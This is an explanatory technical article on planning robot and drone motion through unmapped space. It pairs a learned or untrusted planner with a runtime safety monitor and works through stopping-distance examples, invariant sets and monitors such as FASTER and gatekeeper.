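# Safe planning in unmapped space with a learned planner and a separate runtime safety monitor

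## Background: planning where there is no map, and what it means to be safe for all future time

Motion planning is the branch of robotics that studies how a machine can get from one place to another without hitting anything. Most of its algorithms assume a complete map. A drone searching a damaged building has no such map, and neither does a delivery robot on its first day in a hospital. Robots like these build the map as they go, using cameras and laser scanners that detect only what is within range and in line of sight.

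The goal usually lies outside that coverage, so the robot has to head into space it has no data about without crashing. A common design uses separate pieces of software for reaching the goal and staying safe. A *nominal planner*, which may be a trained neural network, proposes motion toward the goal and need not be safe. A *safety monitor*, which many engineers call a safety filter, checks each proposal while the robot is running and accepts, changes or replaces it.

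### One cycle of the loop

A drone that enters an unmapped office building through a window, with a goal somewhere on the far side, runs through the same loop many times a second. A depth camera measures the distance to the surfaces in front of it. Mapping software merges these measurements into an occupancy grid, a three-dimensional array of small labeled cells. The nominal planner takes the grid and the goal and produces a trajectory, which is a path with times attached. The monitor tests the trajectory and passes on either the original or a safer one. A tracking controller turns the result into motor commands and corrects for gusts and other deviations. By then the drone has moved, and the camera covers a little more of the building when the loop starts again.

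*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a global planner followed by a local planner. The global planner finds a coarse route while ignoring how the robot moves, and the local planner turns a stretch of that route into motion the robot can execute. A learned policy can replace either planner, or map sensor data straight to commands. The monitor comes after the planner and does not depend on what produced the proposal. In a quadrotor experiment for *gatekeeper* (2022), Agrawal, Chen and Panagou replaced the planner with a human pilot and filtered the pilot's commands.

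The monitor's test is about the drone's future, so it needs a model of how the drone moves. The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers that suffices to predict the motion: position, velocity and orientation, for instance. The *control input* $u$ is whatever the robot can set afresh at each control cycle, such as thrust or acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. The *disturbance* $d$ stands for everything the rule leaves out, such as wind, worn motors and plain modelling error. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, put the four together as

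$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $k$ counts control cycles.

Motors and brakes can exert only limited force, so $u$ has to stay within a bounded set, and most of the difficulty in what follows comes from that bound. A robot with unlimited braking could stop instantly, so every position clear of obstacles would be safe.

Because of disturbances, the monitor's designer must choose between a robust and a probabilistic guarantee. A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance within stated limits, while a probabilistic one allows failure with some small probability $\delta$. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things now and then, but worry about it for cars, where dangerous events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them.

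### Three kinds of space, and two ways to read the map

Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, a planner that flew drones through unknown clutter at up to 7.8 m/s, divide all of space into three classes that do not overlap. *Known-free* space is space the sensors have covered and found empty. *Occupied* space is space they have covered and found blocked. *Unknown* space is everything else, including whatever lies beyond the edge of the map. That last clause matters for a drone with little memory. The FASTER map is a box that slides along with the vehicle, so a room that drops out of the box becomes unknown again. The software also grows the occupied and unknown regions by the drone's radius, after which it can treat the drone as a point. (How software derives the labels from noisy measurements is a subject of its own.)

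Known-free space ends either at an obstacle or at the *frontier*, the boundary with unknown space. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) distinguish the two in their model of perception because the robot should stay away from obstacles but go and look at the frontier.

The whole design depends on a convention about unknown cells. The planner may treat them as free, but the monitor treats them as occupied. The two modules agree about every other cell.

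The planner treats unknown space as free because otherwise it could not find a route to a goal in an unseen room. It would also have to plan slower trajectories, as Tordesillas and colleagues explain. A planner confined to known-free space has to end every trajectory at a standstill inside that space, since nothing guarantees that it can go further. When the trajectory is short, the need to brake limits speed along its whole length. Planning through unknown space as well allows longer and faster trajectories, but without any guarantee that they are clear of obstacles.

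Janson and colleagues give an argument, close to a proof, for having the monitor treat all unseen space as solid. They call a policy safe if, given everything the sensors have reported so far, it returns an action that cannot lead to a collision in *any* environment consistent with those reports. An environment in which all unseen space is solid is always consistent with them, so a safe policy must be safe in that worst case. If obstacles stand still and the sensors make no errors, the converse also holds, because every other consistent environment has fewer obstacles. Under those conditions, the monitor only needs to check an action against the worst-case map to know that it is safe in every building the drone could be in.

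Strong prior evidence that a corridor is empty does not guarantee a drone's safety. Janson and colleagues consider a robot whose stopping distance at top speed exceeds the range of its sensors. If the robot runs at top speed and meets an obstacle far enough from the start, it will hit the obstacle, however strongly the prior information suggested that there was none. Such information, including anything a neural network has learned about buildings, can still steer the planner. If the information is wrong, the robot wastes time on a bad route, but this does no harm as long as the monitor ignores the information.

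The monitor thus works with a *perceived safe set*, the states that count as safe based on the measurements so far. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this set always lies inside the true safe set, and the safety guarantee depends on that assumption. If a glass door is labeled known-free, for example, the monitor will certify a flight through it as safe.

### Why a clear position is not enough

Let the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contain every state the robot must never enter, here those in which it overlaps an obstacle. Safety for all future time means

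$$x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } k \ge 0.$$

Hsu and colleagues require safety for all future time, even though missions end, because a mission usually lasts longer than any planner looks ahead, which leaves no natural point at which the requirement could lapse. Their answer to the objection that nobody can promise absolute safety is that the guarantee is conditional. It covers a specified class of failure and holds under specified operating conditions. For the drone, those conditions would include brakes that perform as modelled, wind within the stated limits and correct labels on the map.

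A monitor that only checked whether the drone currently overlaps an obstacle would be nearly useless. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) supplied the missing concept. An *inevitable collision state* is one from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. Here, as is usual, the term covers only states in which the collision has not happened yet. Steven LaValle's textbook section on *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle moving at 100 km/h toward a large wall 2 m away. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 48 m to stop from that speed. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, and a parked car in the same position would be safe.

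The region of such states stays close to the obstacle when the robot is slow and grows as the robot speeds up. If the obstacle is moving, the region also depends on their relative motion, so, as Derajić points out, a robot may be inside it while still far from the obstacle.

Fraichard and Asama applied their concept to a robot with limited sensing in a partly known environment, where it might meet unexpected obstacles. They required motion that always leaves the robot a way to avoid them. Combined with the monitor's convention, this requirement gives the working rule for unmapped space: the robot must never enter a state from which it cannot avoid crossing the frontier.

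### A robot on a line

The simplest case with all the ingredients is a robot that moves along a straight line toward a frontier. Let $s$ be the distance to the frontier, $v$ the speed toward it and $a$ the strongest braking available. There is no disturbance and no reaction delay. Under full braking the robot stops after $v/a$ seconds, and its average speed over that time is $v/2$, so it covers

$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

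No permitted input stops it in less. The state is safe exactly when $s \ge v^2/(2a)$.

Now some numbers. The robot travels at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and has the frontier 3 m ahead. Stopping takes 1 second and 1 m, which leaves 2 m to spare, so the state is safe. It could hold its speed for one more second before it had to brake. The highest safe speed at this distance is the one at which the stopping distance is exactly 3 m:

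$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3} \approx 3.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the same robot is in the same place but moving at 4 m/s, it needs 4 m to stop, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. It has only 3 m of clear floor before the frontier, so even under full braking it crosses the frontier at 2 m/s. It is therefore already in an inevitable collision state with respect to the unknown space.

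The robot may well not hit anything. The corridor beyond the frontier could be empty for another 20 m when the robot needs only 1 m of it. But the monitor cannot distinguish this case from one with a wall just past the frontier, so it has to forbid both. Forbidding motion that would not have caused a collision is called *conservatism*, and the design accepts some of it from the start.

The frontier also moves. If the sensors clear another metre of corridor as the robot rolls forward 1 m, $s$ returns to 3 m, and the robot can keep moving at 2 m/s as long as this continues. It needs to brake only when the sensors reveal new free space too slowly.

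### Sets a robot can stay inside

When the robot moves on a line, one formula determines whether it can stay safe forever. In general, the monitor would have to check an infinite sequence of states, which is impossible. We can instead look for a set of safe states that the robot never has to leave.

A set $\Omega$ of states is *controlled-invariant* if some control policy $\pi$ keeps the robot in it, that is, if

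$$f(x, \pi(x), 0) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega.$$

The zero means that this version leaves out disturbances. The robust version requires the same condition to hold for every disturbance within the limits. The condition covers only one step, but it applies again after each step, so a robot that starts in $\Omega$ and follows $\pi$ stays in $\Omega$ forever. If $\Omega$ also contains no failure states, it is a *safe set*, and checking that the robot's current state is in $\Omega$ is enough to show that following $\pi$ will keep it safe at every future step.

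Finding some safe set is easy. For a ground robot among fixed obstacles, the collision-free states at zero speed form one, because the robot stays safe by never moving. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would return such a robot. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a different set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, mention loiter circles for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a drone that traces the edge of a spreading wildfire. The drone can't stay safe by hovering, because the fire would catch up, but it can by flying straight away faster than the fire can spread.

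Sets like these are small, and a robot confined to one could do little. Ideally, the monitor would use the *maximal safe set*, also known as the viability kernel, which consists of all states from which some control avoids failure forever. This set contains every other safe set and includes only collision-free states. The collision-free states outside it are exactly the inevitable collision states.

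For the robot on the line, the maximal safe set consists of the states with $s \ge v^2/(2a)$ when the robot is approaching the frontier and $s \ge 0$ when it is at rest or moving away. An approaching robot can stay inside this set by braking fully. Its distance $s$ then falls at the rate $v$ and its stopping distance shrinks at the rate $(v/a)\cdot a = v$, so the spare distance $m = s - v^2/(2a)$ stays constant. A robot that approaches with $m = 0$ can therefore stop exactly at the frontier, while one with $m < 0$ crosses it whatever it does.

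Derajić derives this braking curve by hand, as do Hobbs and colleagues, but few systems more complex than this one are easy to solve that way. If the same robot moves in a plane, its state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) computed the maximal safe set of such a robot numerically, using reachability analysis over all four dimensions, as a benchmark for comparing monitors.

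Planning in unmapped space involves two maximal safe sets. The first is for the actual building, and nobody can compute it before the drone has seen the building. The second is for the monitor's model of the building, which treats all unseen space as occupied. Under the assumptions above, the second set lies inside the first and changes whenever the map does.

### How a planner runs out of safe options

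Many local planners use *model predictive control*. At each cycle, they optimise a trajectory over a short horizon, execute only the first part, and then plan again from the new state with fresh data. This does not guarantee safety, even though each trajectory is collision-free over its whole horizon.

The robot on the line is again 3 m from the frontier at 2 m/s, but now it can also accelerate at 2 m/s². Its planner looks 1 second ahead, replans every half second and favours speed. Full acceleration for 1 second covers $2 + 1 = 3$ m, which brings the robot up to the frontier but not across it, so the plan passes. Half a second later, the robot is moving at 3 m/s with 1.75 m left. Even full braking would cover 2 m within the next second, so no plan passes. The robot's stopping distance is 2.25 m, and it will enter unknown space at about 1.4 m/s. It left the maximal safe set roughly 0.4 s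 into the manoeuvre, while still 2 m short of the frontier, when no position in its plan conflicted with the map.

If the sensors had pushed the frontier back in that half second, nothing would have gone wrong, which is presumably why planners like this often work well in practice.

This planner lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later cycle. A longer horizon helps to some extent. For the robot on the line, it solves the problem if the part of the plan left at the next cycle still covers the robot's full stopping time. Other cases have no such simple rule. For example, an aircraft entering a canyon too narrow to turn in would have to look ahead to the canyon's far end. Derajić objects more generally that lengthening the horizon postpones the problem and requires more and more computation.

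The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a controlled-invariant safe set. This guarantees recursive feasibility because the current plan can always be turned into a valid plan for the next cycle, by dropping the step the robot has just executed and appending one step of the policy that keeps it inside the set. The planner may find a better plan, but it always has this one available.

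How well this works depends on the final set. If the one-second plan must end at rest, the robot has to brake immediately, because stopping from 2 m/s takes the full second, and it halts with 2 m of free floor ahead. If the plan may end anywhere in the maximal safe set, the robot can hold 2 m/s for the full second and finish 1 m from the frontier, which is exactly its stopping distance.

The argument assumes that a plan valid in one cycle is still valid in the next. This may not hold for robots that map as they go, because the final set depends on the map, which changes between cycles. The old plan stays valid as long as no cell loses its known-free label, but it may become invalid if someone steps into the corridor or a noisy measurement marks a free cell as occupied. Derajić therefore requires a compatibility condition between the final sets of successive cycles, since the invariance of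 each set alone is not enough.

### Where the design came from

The idea of pairing a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one comes from control software, where Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, an unverified primary controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks for imminent violations of the safety constraints, and when it detects one, a switch hands control to a simple safety controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the safety controller, and they can replace the primary controller without repeating that verification.

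The best-known system with a similar design is Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the "primary controller" in this case. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority as to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Collision avoidance came last because pilots would switch off a system that intervened without need, and one pilot indicated that a single false alarm would probably be enough. Unlike an exploring robot, Auto GCAS has a digital map of the terrain.

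Robotics developed a similar idea through inevitable collision states, and control theory through invariant sets, often using different names for the same things. Hsu and colleagues unified this work under the general notion of a safety filter, an automatic process that monitors a system at runtime and intervenes to prevent failure. An ideal filter allows every command that keeps the next state inside the maximal safe set and overrides the rest. The planner can then pursue its task without accounting for safety, and the robot still achieves the best performance that safe operation permits.

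For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute that ideal filter. Practical monitors approximate it, often with a smaller safe set that they can check quickly, based on a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.

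## Committed trajectories: following the plan only while a safe way out exists

A robot can safely abandon any plan if it starts braking in time to stop inside known-free space. One family of monitors uses this to let the robot follow the nominal plan, even one that leads into unknown space, until the last moment at which a fallback manoeuvre would still keep it safe. The monitor computes the fallback in advance, so the robot always has a complete trajectory that ends somewhere it can safely stay.

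### Two trajectories in every cycle

Tordesillas and colleagues built FASTER around this idea. In each cycle, the drone's computer solves two optimisation problems. One produces the *whole trajectory*, which runs from a point A slightly ahead of the drone to a local goal. This trajectory avoids detected obstacles but may cross unknown space. The other produces the *safe trajectory*, which leaves the whole trajectory at a point R, stays in known-free space and ends with the drone at rest.

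The drone commits to the fast stretch from A to R, followed by the safe trajectory. It normally doesn't reach R, because the next cycle produces a new commitment first. If that cycle fails, the drone follows the safe trajectory past R and brakes.

Point A has to lie ahead of the drone because planning takes time. FASTER places it on the current committed trajectory, with a lead time that is typically 1.25 times the duration of the previous planning cycle. If planning takes longer than this lead time, the new result comes too late and the drone stays on its current committed trajectory. It also stays on that trajectory if either optimisation finds no solution or if the stretch from A to R touches unknown space.

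A later R gives the next cycle more time to finish before the drone has to brake, but it leaves less room for braking. FASTER places R at the last point from which the drone could still stop before the whole trajectory enters unknown space. It estimates this point from the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$, applied separately to each horizontal axis. The estimate is rough, but if it puts R too late, the optimiser finds no safe trajectory and the drone follows its previously committed trajectory for another cycle.

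Because the two optimisations are separate, the final stop does not slow the drone on the stretch it flies. In a simulated turn around a corner, which the drone entered at 4.8 m/s, FASTER planned a speed of 6.02 m/s on that stretch, compared with 5.06 m/s for a planner confined to known-free space.

Tordesillas and colleagues also tested the drone when it committed to the whole trajectory with no safe one in reserve. They hid an obstacle behind a corner and flew five simulated runs at each of three speed limits. At 4 m/s, every run succeeded with or without the safe trajectory. Without it, the drone crashed in three of five runs at 6 m/s and in all five at 8 m/s, while FASTER completed every run. Five runs per speed is not many, but the difference between speeds is easy to explain, because a slow drone still has time to replan after the obstacle comes into view.

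A more recent drone, SUPER, uses the same scheme at much higher speeds. Yunfan Ren and colleagues report in *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) that this micro air vehicle (MAV) flew at more than 20 m/s and failed 35.9 times less often than baseline methods. According to HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours*, SUPER plans two paths every tenth of a second, a fast one that treats unknown areas as safe and a backup through space known to be clear. Its laser scanner detects obstacles up to 70 m away. This range presumably accounts for much of the speed, since the drone has more room to brake when the edge of known space is farther away.

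### gatekeeper: searching for the latest safe switch

FASTER's optimiser uses a simplified model of the drone, and Agrawal and colleagues object that the real drone may be unable to fly the resulting safe trajectory. Their monitor, gatekeeper, replaces the optimiser with a simulation of the robot under the controllers it will actually use. Any planner can supply the nominal trajectory, even if the robot could not follow that trajectory exactly.

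The designer provides a *backup controller* and a *backup set*. The backup controller is a fixed behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that can bring the robot into the backup set within a fixed time $T_B$ and then keep it there. The backup set is a controlled-invariant set of safe states. For a quadrotor, this set could be all hovering states in known-free space.

Cycle $k$ starts at time $t_k$ with a nominal trajectory that covers the next $T_H$ seconds. The monitor picks a *switching time* $T_S$ between 0 and $T_H$ and simulates the robot from its current state. In the simulation, the tracking controller follows the nominal trajectory for $T_S$ seconds, and then the backup controller takes over. The result is a *candidate trajectory* $p$.

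Let $\mathcal{B}_k(t)$ be the perceived safe set for time $t$, given the measurements up to $t_k$, and let $\mathcal{C}_k(t)$ be the backup set. The candidate is *valid* if

$$p(t) \in \mathcal{B}_k(t) \ \text{ for } t_k \le t \le t_{k,B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(t_{k,B}) \in \mathcal{C}_k(t_{k,B}),$$

where $t_{k,B} = t_k + T_S + T_B$ is the end of the simulation. Both sets depend on time because hazards may move. In a building where nothing moves, they change only when the map does.

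A valid candidate is safe forever, even though the simulation covers only a few seconds. The monitor has checked the candidate directly up to $t_{k,B}$, and after that the backup controller keeps the robot in a set of safe states.

The full algorithm is short:

1. Set $T_S = T_H$, so that the candidate follows the entire nominal trajectory before the backup.
2. Simulate the candidate and test whether it is valid.
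3. If it is valid, make it the new committed trajectory and stop.
4. If not, shorten $T_S$ by one step and go back to step 2.
5. If no switching time passes, keep the previous committed trajectory.

The robot always follows the latest committed trajectory, including its backup part if no replacement arrives in time. The search takes little computation because it involves only one bounded number, the switching time. With ten switching times to try, it took a median of 3.4 ms in the wildfire simulation.

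### The robot on the line, with a monitor

The robot from the background section moves at 2 m/s toward a frontier 3 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². Suppose the nominal plan is to hold 2 m/s straight through the frontier and the backup controller brakes fully. The robot covers $2T_S$ metres before the switch and 1 m while braking. The candidate is therefore valid when

$$2T_S + 1 \le 3,$$

and the latest valid switch is after 1.0 s. If a scan then moves the frontier 2 m further away, the right-hand side becomes 5 and the latest valid switch is after 2.0 s. A search that starts at 2 s and goes down in half-second steps gives the following results.

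| Switching time | Robot stops after | Frontier at 3 m | Frontier at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 5 m | invalid | valid |
| 1.5 s | 4 m | invalid | valid |
| 1.0 s | 3 m | valid | valid |
| 0.5 s | 2 m | valid | valid |
| 0 s | 1 m | valid | valid |

If the scan comes half a second into the motion, the robot has 4 m left and can hold its speed for another 1.5 s, so it would still brake 2.0 s after the start. If no scan comes, it brakes after 1.0 s and stops at the frontier.

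The monitor also restrains the planner from the earlier example, which favoured speed and accelerated unsafely at 2 m/s² from this same state. If the robot accelerates for $T_S$ seconds and then brakes, it covers $2T_S^2 + 4T_S + 1$ metres. This distance is 3 m when $T_S = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$ s, which is exactly when the robot reaches the edge of the maximal safe set. With a fine enough search over $T_S$, the robot would accelerate up to that point and then brake. A search in half-second steps would find only $T_S = 0$, so the robot would brake at once.

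The switch can come this late only because full braking is the best possible escape when moving along a line. If the backup braked at only 1 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s would take 2 m, and a robot holding that speed would have to switch after 0.5 s instead of 1.0 s.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes an older monitor that tests a single switching time. Bastani designed it for neural networks that learn to control a robot by trial and error in a simulator. In each control cycle, the monitor simulates one step of the learned policy, followed by the backup controller for up to a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot reaches the backup set without entering an unsafe state, the real robot takes the learned policy's step. Otherwise it takes the backup controller's step.

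*Model predictive shielding* is therefore gatekeeper with the switching time $T_S$ fixed at one control cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal plan alone whenever shielding does, provided gatekeeper's search includes that switching time.

For the robot on the line, the two monitors accept the same plans, because a robot that can brake safely later can also brake safely now. They differ when the backup becomes possible only after some progress. The aircraft at the mouth of the narrow canyon is an example if its backup is to circle and the map already shows the canyon, and a wide basin 10 s further on, as free. Model predictive shielding keeps the aircraft out because it would have no room to circle one step into the canyon. Gatekeeper, searching over switching times up to 12 s, finds a valid candidate that circles in the basin. The search has to reach that far,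 and Kim and colleagues point out that with a short horizon or a coarse grid, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding.

Bastani splits the backup controller into two parts. A *recovery policy* tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state, and an *equilibrium policy* keeps it there. A running robot, for example, would slow to a standstill and then stay upright. The recovery policy can itself be a neural network without guarantees, because the monitor simulates it before relying on it. If the recovery policy is poor, the monitor intervenes more often, but the robot stays safe. If the simulation runs out of time, the monitor can treat the learned policy's step as unsafe and use the backup.

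Bastani's proof covers robots whose dynamics are known and free of disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances with the same kind of two-part backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the idea with a statistical model of the dynamics. Its safety proof relies on the backup controller and an analysis of the model's uncertainty, not on the learned policy. This requires the strong assumption that the designer already has a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller keeps the robot.

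### Why the robot stays safe

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a robot running gatekeeper stays in the true safe set $\mathcal{S}(t)$ for all future time. The proof has four premises:

- Everything the robot perceives as safe really is safe, so $\mathcal{B}_k(t) \subset \mathcal{S}(t)$ in every cycle.
- Every cycle has a backup controller and a backup set $\mathcal{C}_k(t) \subset \mathcal{S}(t)$, and the controller keeps the robot in that set once it is inside.
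- The robot stays within a known distance of the trajectory it is following, despite disturbances and errors in its estimated position.
- The robot starts on a valid committed trajectory.

The nominal planner only has to produce trajectories, which may be unsafe or impossible to fly. For each candidate, the validity test checks whether the robot can reach the backup set from its current state and whether the way there is safe, so the backup premise does not include either condition. A robot standing still in space it has already scanned can easily meet the starting premise by committing to stay put.

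The proof is by induction and first assumes perfect tracking. The initial committed trajectory is valid, so it lies in $\mathcal{B}_0$ until the end of the simulated period and in $\mathcal{C}_0$ from then on. Both sets lie inside $\mathcal{S}$, so this trajectory is safe forever.

Now assume that the commitment from cycle $k$ is safe forever. If a candidate passes the test in cycle $k+1$, it becomes the new commitment, and it is safe for the same reason as the initial one, with $\mathcal{B}_{k+1}$ and $\mathcal{C}_{k+1}$ in place of $\mathcal{B}_0$ and $\mathcal{C}_0$. If none passes, the robot keeps the commitment from cycle $k$, which is safe by assumption. Every commitment is therefore safe, and the robot always follows one.

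### Does the map have to grow?

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that perceived safe sets only grow, so that $\mathcal{B}_k(t) \subset \mathcal{B}_{k+1}(t)$, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. It only requires that the latest perceived safe set lie inside the true one when a new trajectory is committed, and that a trajectory committed earlier be safe in the actual building, whatever the latest map shows.

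Tordesillas and colleagues make the same point explicitly for FASTER. Their theorem assumes a static world and a noise-free map, but it does not require known-free space to grow. FASTER would not meet that requirement, because its sliding map drops the space behind the drone. As a result, the drone may be following a trajectory partly outside its map. They call this a form of data compression, since the trajectory still records that the space is free after the map has dropped it.

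Model predictive control with a safe final set had a problem when the map changed, because the old plan had to remain valid on the new map. A committed trajectory has to pass the safety test only once, as long as the map was correct at the time.

A perceived safe set can shrink because a noisy measurement marks a free cell as occupied, in which case the old commitment is still safe. It can also shrink because the drone detects a wire in space it had labeled known-free. The original label was then wrong, which violates the perception premise, and the old commitment may run through the wire. The drone may be unable to tell these cases apart, and the algorithm as written keeps the old commitment in both unless a new candidate passes. An engineer would probably want to add an emergency stop.

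Growth of the perceived safe set does matter for progress. When the set shrinks, fewer candidate trajectories pass the safety check, and the robot is more likely to execute its backup.

### Margins for error, and how to avoid getting stuck

Real robots drift off their trajectories and know their own position only approximately. Let $r$ be the largest possible distance between the robot's true and estimated states when a candidate starts. The tracking premise provides two further bounds. One, $\beta(r, t)$, limits the effect of that initial error after $t$ seconds and shrinks over time. The other, $\gamma(\bar{w})$, limits the lasting effect of disturbances and measurement errors of size up to $\bar{w}$. The robot then always stays within

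$$R = \beta(r, 0) + \gamma(\bar{w})$$

of its committed trajectory. The monitor requires each candidate to keep a distance of at least $R$ from the edge of the perceived safe set. This amounts to the common practice of inflating obstacles by a safety margin, with a formula for how large the margin should be.

The backup set has to keep a larger distance, $R + r$, from every unsafe state. A margin of $R$ would be enough for safety here too, but the robot could get stuck.

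Suppose $R$ and $r$ are both 0.1 m and a drone has carried out its backup and is hovering. If the backup set had a margin of only $R$, the planned hovering point could be 0.1 m from the edge of the safe region. The drone's estimated position may differ from that point by up to 0.1 m, so it could lie at the edge. Every new candidate has to start at the estimated position and keep 0.1 m away from the edge, so all of them would then fail at their first instant. The drone is safe, but it may hover there indefinitely, even if the nominal plan leads directly away from the obstacle.

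With a margin of $R + r$, the hovering point is at least 0.2 m from the edge and the estimated position is at least 0.1 m from it, which leaves room for a new candidate to start. This works as long as the disturbances are small enough for the tracking error to settle to $r$ or less.

The margins delay the robot on the line only slightly. It must stop 0.2 m short of the frontier, so its latest valid switch moves from 1.0 s to 0.9 s.

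Agrawal and colleagues also used these margins for their quadrotor. They measured tracking errors of 5 to 10 cm in trial flights and set $R$ to 0.1 m. The tracking premise depended on those measurements, and the margin did not allow for a gust stronger than any in the trials.

### Tests on a quadrotor

Agrawal and colleagues tested gatekeeper in 15 simulated worlds, each a corridor 50 m long and 10 m wide with cylinders scattered through it. The quadrotor had to fly 54 m at a target speed of 1 m/s without a prior map. Its depth camera had a range of 8 m and a horizontal field of view of 87 degrees. The backup controller stopped the drone, and the longest switching time was 2 s.

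The comparison filter was based on model predictive control. It used the same perceived safe set and also required each trajectory to end at rest, but it optimised the trajectory to stay close to the nominal one. The drone did not collide with anything under either filter. The table groups the results by difficulty and gives the average speed over the five worlds in each group, including those in which the drone did not reach the goal.

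| Worlds | Goals reached, gatekeeper | Goals reached, predictive filter | Mean speed, gatekeeper | Mean speed, predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy | 5 | 5 | 0.61 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 5 medium | 4 | 3 | 0.67 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 5 hard | 4 | 2 | 0.71 m/s | 0.51 m/s |

The drone reached the goal in 13 worlds with gatekeeper and in 10 with the predictive filter. A safe route may not have existed in every world.

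Gatekeeper and the predictive filter differ most clearly in computation time. Gatekeeper's median was a little over 3 ms in every world, while the predictive filter's ranged from 14 to 57 ms. Worst-case times matter more for a monitor that must finish on time, and these were below 13 ms for gatekeeper and between 151 and 219 ms for the predictive filter. A monitor that runs 20 times a second, as gatekeeper did on the real drone, has 50 ms per cycle.

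Gatekeeper was slower than the predictive filter in all five easy worlds, averaging 0.35 m/s against 0.90 m/s in one of them, though Agrawal and colleagues describe the average speeds as similar. They don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the predictive filter can bend a trajectory around an obstacle, whereas gatekeeper can only follow the nominal plan or brake. Gatekeeper's advantage in the hard worlds is about as large as its disadvantage in the easy ones, and five worlds per group are too few to conclude much about speed.

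The hardware test used an 820 g quadrotor that did all its mapping, planning and filtering on board. The planner first sent it toward a 0.45 m gap between two obstacles, which was wide enough for the 0.3 m drone. But gatekeeper required 0.58 m, the sum of the drone's diameter, 0.075 m for the size of a map cell and 0.2 m for the margins $R$ and $r$. No candidate trajectory passed the check, so the drone executed its backup, which was to stop and turn on the spot.

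The safety theorem would still have held if the drone had stayed there forever. The planner still treated the gap as passable and could have kept proposing the same route. To prevent this, the software placed a virtual obstacle on the rejected route, which forced the planner to find another. The software did this nine times in that run before the drone reached the goal.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to avoid simplified models. Agrawal and colleagues had criticised FASTER for using one, but they validated the quadrotor's trajectories with the same kind of model. They had tried a more accurate model, but communication delays between the onboard computers degraded its performance.

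The validity test would also approve trajectories that aren't sensible, such as ones that jerk the drone back and forth without hitting anything. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a better backup could stop the drone where it has the best view of unknown space, which would help it find a way forward.

### What a better backup is worth

The safety proof works with any backup that meets the premises, but a better one lets the robot follow its plan for longer. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, found a way to measure the loss. Let $\ell(t)$ be a cost for deviating from the nominal trajectory, which is zero when the robot is exactly on it and positive otherwise. A candidate that switches at time $t_s$ costs nothing before then, so its total cost over the planning horizon is

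$$\bar{B} = \int_{t_s}^{t_k + T_H} \ell(t)\, dt.$$

No trajectory can have a negative cost, so the cost of the best safe trajectory is at most $\bar{B}$ lower than the candidate's. The monitor can compute $\bar{B}$ during the mission without finding the best trajectory. Agrawal and Panagou also change the selection rule so that the monitor picks the valid switch with the lowest cost, which need not be the latest.

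In a simulated demonstration of the method, three vehicles that could not stop had to fly in formation through 24 no-go zones. The leader had a safe path from the start, and the followers' backup was to join that path. With gatekeeper, every vehicle stayed out of the zones, and the computation took 3.61 s in total. A conventional trajectory optimiser took 302.65 s and still let vehicles enter the zones.

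### When the backup runs out

Agrawal and colleagues write that their quadrotor can hover indefinitely at the end of a valid candidate trajectory, although it can hover for only 15 minutes. They state in a footnote that they do not take its limited battery life into account.

The hovering states form a controlled-invariant set if the state consists of position, velocity and orientation, but not if it also includes battery charge, because hovering uses up charge and no control input can prevent that. The theorem is still correct, but the real drone does not satisfy its premise about the backup, so the guarantee "for all future time" holds for at most 15 minutes.

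*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) solves this by requiring the backup to end where the robot can renew the resource. A *budget state* $b$ tracks how much of the resource the robot has used and must never exceed a limit $B$. It rises at a known rate that depends on what the robot is doing, and drops back to a fixed starting value inside a *renewal set*, such as a charging station.

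The validity test still requires the candidate to stay in known-free space. It now also requires the budget state to stay within $B$ along the whole candidate, and the candidate to end in a renewal set that the robot has already found. The robot must be able to remain in that set, so that it qualifies as a backup set. The induction then works as before. When no new candidate passes, the old commitment still leads to a place where the robot is safe and the budget state stays at its starting value.

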